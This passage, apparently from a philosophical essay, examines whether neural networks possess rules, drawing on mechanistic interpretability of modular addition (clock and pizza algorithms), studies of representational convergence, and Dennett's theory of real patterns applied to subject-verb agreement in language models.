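For 70 and 60, this is (−0.731)(−0.981) − (−0.682)(−0.193), or about 0.586, which is the cosine of the angle for 17. A similar identity gives the sine. The network can then score every possible answer $c$ by

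$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 for 17 and lower for every other answer. But 16 and 18 both score 0.998, so a little noise could produce a mistake. The remedy is to use several circles and multiply all the angles on each one by a different whole number, called the circle's frequency. With frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, weighted equally, 17 scores 5 in total, and 16 and 18 each score about −2.

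In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method, with these five frequencies, in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the problems. The network soon got those right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, it quite suddenly learned to solve the others too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

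The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by removing either the five frequencies or everything else from the network's output. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, even for problems it had memorised, while its results stayed the same. It then lost the memorised answers, because training penalised large weights and the circles needed less weight than the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a general method and a partial list of answers. In the finished network, removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70 percent.

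### A second procedure

The cosine identity multiplies a number that depends on $a$ by a number that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies shares by values, and both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar transformer with fixed attention shares to add modulo 59, and it learned to do so perfectly by a different method. They called this method the pizza and the one described above the clock.

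The pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. In the example with 113 numbers, the midpoint of 70 and 60 lies in the direction of 65, at 207.1°. The numbers 10 and 7 also add up to 17, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8.5, at 27.1°, exactly opposite. All the midpoints for 17 lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can treat opposite points alike by ignoring signs, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. The scores for an answer $c$ on one circle are:

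$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.96 for 70 and 60, but only 0.01 for 70 and 13, which are on almost opposite sides of the circle. All the scores for 70 + 13 are close to zero, so the network can barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Other circles make up for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, it got 32.8 percent of the problems right, and with three it got 91.4 percent. The network with ordinary attention got every problem right with three circles.

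Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was partly fixed and partly adjustable. As they increased the adjustable part, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, though some seemed to use a mixture. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later work.

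### One method behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows one to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by solving two smaller problems, modulo 7 and modulo 13.

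This doesn't work for 113, which is prime, but the circles allow something similar. On the circle with frequency 14, the numbers nearest to 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. On the circle with frequency 35, they are 59 and 88, followed by 46 and 101. If each circle narrows the answer to 17 and its four nearest neighbors on that circle, 17 is the only number in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, and the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes a majority vote among frequencies.

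McCracken and colleagues examined networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's designs. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave of the same frequency in $b$. Under many training settings, they could replace neurons with exact waves without reducing accuracy.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency in the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same disc of midpoints. The paper concludes that a pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

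*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this finding. Zhong and colleagues had measured how far the score of the correct answer is independent of $a - b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.85 for their clock network and 0.17 for their pizza network. The later paper trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules, and every one of them got at least 0.976, which is more clock-like than the original clock. Both findings can be right, because the earlier one concerns the inputs to the first layer and the later one concerns the final scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found that a design that receives the two numbers side by side keeps both positions in its first layer, and that its output depends much less on the difference between the numbers. Researchers also need to be careful when they infer a network's rule from how well a formula fits, because *Grokking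 Can Be Steered* reports that the clock formula explains 81 percent of the variation in the scores of an ideal pizza network, and the pizza formula explains the same share for an ideal clock network.

The conditions for having the general algorithm are also easier to meet than they may sound. McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets so broadly that, as they acknowledge, every neuron that computes a wave meets their condition. Showing that two networks share the algorithm is therefore largely a matter of showing that both use waves. This is a substantial discovery, since a memorised list would fail the test, but the networks may still combine the waves differently.

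### How finely to tell rules apart

Whether two networks have the same rule depends on what counts as a difference between rules. One can compare what the networks compute (their function), how they compute it (their algorithm) or which parts carry out the computation (their mechanism). The algorithm can also be described in more or less detail.

| Two networks that add modulo 113 | Same answers | Same general algorithm | Same procedure | Same mechanism |
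|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list and clock | yes | no | no | no |
| Clock and pizza | yes | yes | no | no |
| Two clocks with different frequencies | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A clock and a copy with two neurons exchanged | yes | yes | yes | yes, apart from position |

If function is all that matters, every network that adds correctly has the same rule, including one that has memorised every answer. A list of those answers would fit in a real network, unlike a list for English. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has over 200,000 weights, more than enough to store 12,769 answers. Comparing networks by function therefore removes the distinction between having a rule and conforming to it. Comparing them by mechanism is too strict, because two networks that start from different random weights will hardly ever match part for part, so almost no rule could occur in more than one network.

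Davies's test excludes the list, because each answer in it has a separate cause. It doesn't exclude the clock or the pizza, because every circle contributes to all 12,769 answers. But we can't use the test to decide whether the clock and the pizza have the same rule, because it compares a network with a theory, and the theorist decides how much the theory includes. Suppose that, in the theory, each number has a position on a circle and the answer's position is the sum of the other two. If the theory includes nothing else, it is true of both networks. If it also includes finding the answer's position from a midpoint, it is true only of the pizza. The pizza network has tacit knowledge of both theories, so it can share one rule with the clock and not the other.

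The networks therefore determine whether they are alike at each level of detail, but nothing in them seems to make one level the right one. The right level can instead depend on what we want to explain. If a bird pecks at anything red, mentioning that its target was crimson doesn't help explain why it pecked. Similarly, whether a network multiplies or averages doesn't matter for explaining why it answers 17 and not 18 to 70 + 60, but it matters a great deal for explaining why one network is much less certain about 70 + 13 than about 70 + 60.

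McCracken and colleagues similarly complain that researchers who expect networks to converge rarely say what kind of structure should be the same, or at what level. They place their own algorithm at the first of Marr's levels. This seems too high, since a list of the same answers would automatically share that level. Peacocke's level 1.5 fits better, because both procedures use information about positions on circles.

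The wording of the agreement rule suggests how abstractly to compare two networks. "Plural subjects take plural verbs" mentions the subject's number and the verb's form, but not how information gets from one to the other. The LSTM and pythia-1b both store the subject's number, carry it forward and use it to choose the verb. At that level of abstraction they plausibly share the rule, although a more detailed theory, with separate axioms for singular and plural subjects, might be true only of the LSTM.

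The comparison gets harder if a network has several procedures for one task, as Zhong's mixed networks may. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is normal in large language models. In their account, many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability produce an output, and different combinations of them can be enough for the same task, so no single mechanism is indispensable. Two models could then share nearly all their mechanisms but differ in which ones usually determine the answer.

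### Do large models become more alike?

Researchers can't yet describe most of the algorithms in large models, so they compare representations instead. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some process only images and others only text.

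Despite its name, the Platonic representation hypothesis differs from Katz's Platonism, because a statistical model inside a network is a physical state with effects, however many networks share it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that Huh and colleagues don't make clear what the networks are converging on. They describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation, so representations can't become more like it in the way they become more like one another.

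The activations of two models can't be compared number by number, because their units have no common order and often differ in number, and even exchanging two units within one model would change the result. Researchers compare relations between inputs instead. They might give 1,024 photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model, and then find the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If a photograph of a harbour and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, the overlap for that item is 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

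$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of items, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so it depends on how similar the items are as well as which are closest.

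Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher scores by chance. With CKA, the score for unrelated activations rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models offer more chances of a good one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and found the score $\tau$ that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

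$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

The correction turns a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 into 0.14. In 204 pairs of image and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85, since chance gives an overlap of only about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

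Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the collection. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used collections of up to 15 million items. In larger collections, each model's closest match was better, but the two models often no longer had the same match. A small collection may contain only one other harbour, which becomes the match for both models, whereas a huge collection may contain thousands.

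Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different kinds of agreement. If the collection grows and $k$ stays at ten, the neighbour test covers smaller distances. When they increased $k$ in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable for some sets of models. They also question the correction to CKA, which can remove a real trend when researchers take the best match over all layers. When fixed layers are compared, CKA still rises with the size of the language model, so convergence in overall distances remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had found further evidence of shared structure in the shortest network of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by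 two models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the neighbour test.

Similarity can also arise without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. Untrained networks of similar design presumably preserve similarities already in the text, such as shared words. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that produce the answer, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

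### Similar representations and shared rules

Two models can have identical representations and opposite rules, since the same feature for plural subjects can make one model favor "are" and the other favor "is". If the models differed only in how they use this feature to choose a verb, their earlier activations would get a perfect score on every measure of similarity.

Conversely, a low similarity score doesn't show that two networks have different rules. Take two clock networks for addition modulo 113, one with a single circle of frequency 14 and the other with a single circle of frequency 35. They follow the same procedure, but the two nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25 in the first network and 59 and 88 in the second. The neighbours of all the other numbers differ in the same way, so the neighbour overlap for $k = 2$ is zero, which is worse than chance. CKA is also zero. Real networks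 use several circles and might share some of them, so their scores may not be this low.

A high score also doesn't show what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models could come from correlations unrelated to the things they supposedly represent. It suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

Different sparse autoencoders can extract different features from the same model, so a feature in one model that has no match in another may reflect the autoencoders rather than a difference between the models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) adds that methods that compare features between models assume that only a few underlying factors produce each input, and that training recovers those factors.

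A better test is whether one model can use another's states. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a translation. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable. The translation has to be simple and work on new inputs, because a powerful one could do the task by itself, as Sutter and colleagues found with causal abstraction.

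To test for a shared rule of subject-verb agreement, a researcher could fit the translation on ordinary text and then move only the state for the subject's number from one model into the other. If the second model changed its verb correctly for nouns not used to fit the translation, the two models would share a state for number that plays the same part in choosing a verb, as well as a similar arrangement of words. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* gives partial evidence of this, with an agreement axis that steers models of very different sizes. But an axis that works within each model could still feed different procedures, just as a disc of midpoints can lead to scores that look like those of either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

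## The view that rules are real patterns

If one axis can steer two models that choose verbs by different procedures, the rule they share may not be in either procedure. Dennett defended a similar view about beliefs in *Real Patterns* (1991). Applied to networks, his view implies that a network has the agreement rule if the rule is a short and reliable way to describe and predict the network's verbs, even if no single part of the network corresponds to the rule.

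### A description shorter than the data

Dennett begins with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed the same five black bars in all of them and then added random noise, more to some than to others. A bit map of one picture gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. A shorter message might describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

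The saving depends on the noise. If a share $p$ of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient list of exceptions takes about $900\,H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars takes some extra bits, but it still shortens the message for the two of Dennett's pictures that have 25 percent noise. For the noisiest picture, it doesn't shorten the message at all. The same program produced that picture, but Dennett thinks it would be close to a contradiction to say that the picture contains a pattern nobody could ever discern.

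A real pattern also helps with prediction. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and makes fewer errors. If both get rich, both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much money errors lose and how much effort calculation takes.

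The same trade-off applies to verbs. Suppose that in 1,000 sentences, a network's choice between "is" and "are" matches the most recent noun 95 percent of the time and the subject 99 percent of the time. Listing the exceptions takes about 286 bits for the first pattern and 81 for the second. The subject rule gives the shorter description if stating it takes fewer than about 205 bits more than stating the noun rule. But both patterns are real by Dennett's test as long as each rule, together with its exceptions, takes fewer bits than the list of 1,000 verbs.

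In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as running two different programs. Both think the machine occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett holds that there is no answer to which program the machine is really running. He would presumably say the same about whether pythia-1b has the agreement rule and sometimes makes errors, or follows a more complicated rule perfectly. Evidence about what causes the errors might make one description more useful, but it wouldn't show that the other was false.

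### Gliders, chess and beliefs

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off or stays off. If the only cells on are three in a horizontal row, the middle one has two neighbours on and stays on, while the end ones have one each and turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

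Another arrangement of five cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. After 400 ticks, it will have moved 100 cells diagonally if nothing gets in its way. Applying the rule to every cell 400 times gives the same result. No cell moves, but someone who treats gliders as moving objects can predict what happens with far less work.

People have shown how to build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar objects. A version that could also copy itself would need about $10^{13}$ cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell measured a millimetre. If this computer played chess, someone who knew how to read its symbols could predict its next move by working out a good move. This would be less reliable than calculating every cell, because the program might play badly, but far faster.

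Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this sort. You can predict that someone will duck a thrown brick by assuming they believe it will hit them, without tracing the light from the brick to their eyes and the signals from there to their muscles. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required the pattern to exist as structures in the brain. Dennett replies that a neat pattern can come from a messy process. He made bars much like the originals by a second method, starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly giving all the dots in a small window the colour of the majority. Someone who knows which method produced the bars can still reasonably ignore the difference and describe both pictures as bars. Likewise, Dennett writes, a rule of thought needn't be represented in the thinker, any more than birds' wings contain the principles of aerodynamics.

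Dennett argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has found a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. On this account, the subject's grammatical number can cause the verb's form, because changing the number changes the verb, whichever noun is involved.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points and so abstract objects. He asks which abstract objects are worth using, and sets aside whether they exist in the Platonist's sense. The centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost is just as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use in science.

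### Limiting the number of patterns

James Ladyman and Don Ross adopted Dennett's idea in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go* but thought it counted too many patterns as real. McAllister (2026) explains in *Is any pattern nonreal?* that they also didn't want a pattern's reality to depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. They kept the requirement of projectibility, which means that a pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which it was first found. They also kept the requirement that a pattern shorten the description of the data, but restated it in terms of logical depth, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to reproduce the data from a very short description. Their main addition was that a real pattern must be indispensable. If a physically possible device could make the same predictions using another real pattern of lower logical depth, the first pattern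 doesn't count as real.

As McAllister reads this condition, at most one pattern in any set of data can be real. Agreement with the subject and agreement with the most recent noun then couldn't both be real patterns in the same verbs. McAllister thinks this restriction is arbitrary. Oceanographers find several patterns in measurements of sea level. The sea bulges at the equator because the Earth rotates, it is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and tides and currents cause smaller differences. Each pattern has its own causes, so there is no reason to call only one of them real.

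McAllister goes on to argue that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data $E$ are the sum of any pattern $A$ you like and a remainder:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)$$

Which pattern gives the shortest description depends partly on the remainder, which other causes can change without affecting whatever produced the pattern. It also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the subject rule in the earlier example takes 300 more bits to state than the latest-noun rule. The latest-noun rule then gives the shorter description of 1,000 sentences. With 2,000 sentences, the subject rule's saving on exceptions doubles to about 411 bits, which exceeds the 300 extra bits, so it gives the shorter description even though the network is the same. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

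This would be a serious problem for rules, since every network would have every rule, with more or less noise. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman suggests a solution, which is that a real object in science shows up in more than one kind of data. Physicists accepted atoms partly because several unrelated methods of counting them gave the same number. The Game of Life is a misleading example here, because the cells are the only data and the mechanism that changes them is hidden in whatever computer runs the game. Ladyman also denies that gliders really cause anything, which weakens Dennett's easy inference from prediction to causal power.

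McAllister also rejects appeals to agreement between different datasets. But he allows no assumptions about what the world contains, a very strict standard for someone studying a network. Researchers already know the network's parts and can change them, so they can check whether a pattern in the verbs also helps to predict the activations and the effects of interventions, which most arbitrary patterns would not do.

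### Nefdt's real patterns in language

Ryan Nefdt applied the idea to language in *Language, Science, and Structure* (2023). Nefdt's *Real patterns and the structure of language* explains that a grammar is a set of rules that compresses the patterns in a language, such as the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Suppose a small language has 500 singular and 500 plural noun phrases, and 500 singular and 500 plural verb phrases. One rule that joins singular noun phrases with singular verb phrases, and another that does the same for plurals, produce 500,000 sentences from these 2,000 phrases.

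Nefdt's position is a form of structural realism, the view that successful sciences describe the structure of the world even when they are wrong about the objects in it. Nefdt (2026), in *Patterns and Linguistic Reality*, restates the three conditions that a linguistically real pattern must meet:

1. Someone could predict or project it from the language data.
2. A strong generative grammar, one that assigns structures to sentences as well as listing them, can model it.
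3. There is a unique mapping between its strings of words and their structures, such as trees or graphs.

The philosopher Kate Stanton objected in 2025 that these conditions count far too many things as languages. As Nefdt reports, her example is the map of the routes from Liverpool Central railway station. She treats each station as a state of a simple machine and each route as a step between states. The probability of each step depends on how likely someone is to get from one station to the other in a given time. With a few more definitions, the map meets all three conditions and would therefore be a language.

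Nefdt replies that Stanton misread the first condition, which is about what is *grammatically* projectible. More importantly, he argues that structure alone doesn't make a pattern linguistic. Languages are patterns in linguistic communities, which he regards as complex biological systems, and no such community produces the railway map as its language. Stanton had anticipated this answer and argued that if the community isn't defined by its structure, language isn't strictly structure. Nefdt accepts that language isn't only structure and claims only that structure is primary.

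This reply excludes the railway, but the three conditions then no longer settle what is linguistic without facts about where a pattern comes from. The reply also leaves the position of a language model unclear. Pythia-1b learned from text that a community wrote, and Nefdt counts translation apps as part of the environment that shapes linguistic structure, so he could treat the model's sentences as belonging to the same pattern as the community's. But then the pattern is mainly in the community, which leaves open what the model must be like to have learned it.

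Quine's equivalent grammars raise another difficulty. Viger (2026), in *Ryan Nefdt, Language, Science, and Structure*, asks why there couldn't be many grammars that produce the same sentences and that no one could shorten further, but that still fail to represent the structure of English. Viger suggests that evidence from other fields, including psychological evidence about speakers, might narrow the choice. That seems right, but it means looking for the pattern in more than the sentences.

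### The 2026 exchange about language models

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply Dennett's idea directly to networks in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They expect the processes behind subject-verb agreement in a model to be messy and varied, and to match categories such as "grammatical subject" only roughly, but they still think it would be a mistake to drop that category. Dennett imagined aliens who could use physics to predict that a clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, but who had no idea that a person wanted coffee. A theory of agreement that mentioned only circuits and never subjects would have the same fault.

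Subject-verb agreement is somewhat noisy in both GPT-2 and people. In one set of test sentences, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after plural subjects, but did so only 79 percent of the time after singular subjects. People produced the right verb in 85 percent of such sentences. On Dennett's view, the agreement rule can still be a real pattern in both despite these errors.

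Futrell and Mahowald use the example of c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree. A phrase c-commands the phrase beside it in the tree and everything inside that phrase. Linguists use the relation to explain why "The boys' mother hurt themselves" is wrong. "The boys" is inside the subject, so it doesn't c-command "themselves". Researchers might hope to find a neuron that is active exactly when one phrase c-commands another. Futrell and Mahowald think results this tidy are unlikely in systems as distributed as neural networks, but they don't take the absence of a "c-command neuron" as evidence that c-command is unreal. In their view, a pattern can explain behaviour without matching any single mechanism.

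In the LSTM and in pythia-1b, a few identifiable parts do much of the computation for agreement, which is tidier than the real-patterns view suggests. The view is more useful for fillers and gaps, which a Pythia model seems to handle with a family of related mechanisms.

In their commentary, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the pattern is in the language or in the head. They also ask whether Futrell and Mahowald have the idea backwards, since complex patterns in the Game of Life come from a simple rule, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe simple grammatical patterns on top of something complicated. Futrell and Mahowald reply that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to this belief, but attributing beliefs to people still helps us predict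 what they do.

The two comparisons are more alike than either side admits. A transformer's basic operations are simple too, like the rule for the cells. The arrangement of its weights is complicated, as is the arrangement of $10^{13}$ cells that play chess, and in both cases a simpler description applies at a higher level. Whether the pattern is in the language or in the head is harder to settle by analogy. If the pattern is only in the language, a printed book contains it as much as a network does. Futrell and Mahowald want linguistic structure to exist in minds and networks as well, so they need to say what about a mind or network makes the pattern its own.

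Millière is sympathetic to real patterns but argues that the article understates what interpretability can offer. Researchers may be able to find out which algorithms models have learned for linguistic tasks, beyond showing that a grammar describes the output well. Futrell and Mahowald share the hope but expect less clear answers. They note that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, and that researchers looking for a circuit that computes a grammatical function exactly won't find one in a brain either. Their caution is reasonable, but Millière could accept that a mechanism matches a rule only approximately and still hold that the mechanism determines which rule a model has.

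Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz are much more hostile, and call Futrell and Mahowald's middle position an illusion. Rawski, with another co-author, had already contributed to a line of criticism which holds that we can learn nothing about language from the success of language models. A sufficiently flexible network can approximate almost any pattern, much as Ptolemy's astronomy could reproduce almost any path of a planet by adding more circles. If that were all, finding grammar in a network's output would be uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald answer that what a network could represent matters less than what it tends to learn. Large networks can memorise their training data, yet they often generalise well because training favours some patterns over others. This is a good answer to the charge that the models' success is uninformative, but it doesn't show that every network that fits the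 pattern has learned it in the same sense.

### A list and a shared component

Suppose a small language has 100 subjects, 50 singular and 50 plural. One network stores a separate verb for each subject. Another has a component that registers whether the subject is plural, and the network uses that component's state to choose every verb. Both networks always produce the same, correct verbs, so "plural subjects take plural verbs" shortens the description of both sets of outputs equally and predicts both perfectly. If having a rule only means showing the pattern in behaviour, both networks have the rule.

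Dennett seems willing to accept this kind of result, since he thinks we may ignore which process produced a pattern. His remark that a list of names is a very inefficient way to state a generalisation ("Alf is tall and Bill is tall and ...") doesn't distinguish the networks, because it is about descriptions, and we can describe the first network's verbs with the short rule however inefficiently the network stores them. His account of causal power doesn't distinguish them either, because both networks change the verb if we change the subject from singular to plural.

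Futrell and Mahowald, however, worry that a model might memorise its data, "giving the appearance of linguistic competence without really having it", and they cite experiments to show that models do more than memorise. These experiments would be irrelevant if the pattern in the output were enough.

A defender could first reply that the shared component can handle a new case, such as a 101st subject, if the network registers its grammatical number, while the list has no entry for it. This reply is usually enough in practice, because no list could cover English. But it doesn't help when the two networks agree on every possible input, as a clock network and a complete list of sums modulo 113 would.

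The defender therefore has to include the effects of changing the network's internals. Changing one entry in the list changes one verb, while altering the shared component to register plural subjects as singular changes 50. Both sets of results have short descriptions, so compressibility isn't enough. Only the second description mentions plurals, since the first is just "each entry controls the verb for its own subject". On this amended view, a network has the agreement rule if the rule helps to compress and predict the effects of internal changes as well as the verbs. This would satisfy Ladyman, who requires real patterns to support claims about what would happen in other circumstances and to show up in more than one kind of data.

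The amended view gives the same verdict on these two networks as Davies's test for a shared cause, but the two views still differ about less tidy networks. Suppose a network has 60 plural subjects and three components, with each subject depending on two components and each component serving 40 subjects. No single component is a common factor for the whole rule, so a supporter of Davies would have to argue that the three together count as one common factor. A supporter of real patterns does not need that argument, because the rule still gives a useful though noisy prediction that disabling any one component will affect only plural subjects, and two thirds of them.

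They also disagree about ties between grammars. Davies holds that there is a fact about which of two equivalent grammars a speaker has, because the grammars group causes differently. A follower of Dennett could also settle many such cases with internal evidence. But if two grammars, each with its own exceptions, still predicted the verbs and the effects of every intervention equally well, the follower of Dennett would say that the network has both rules.
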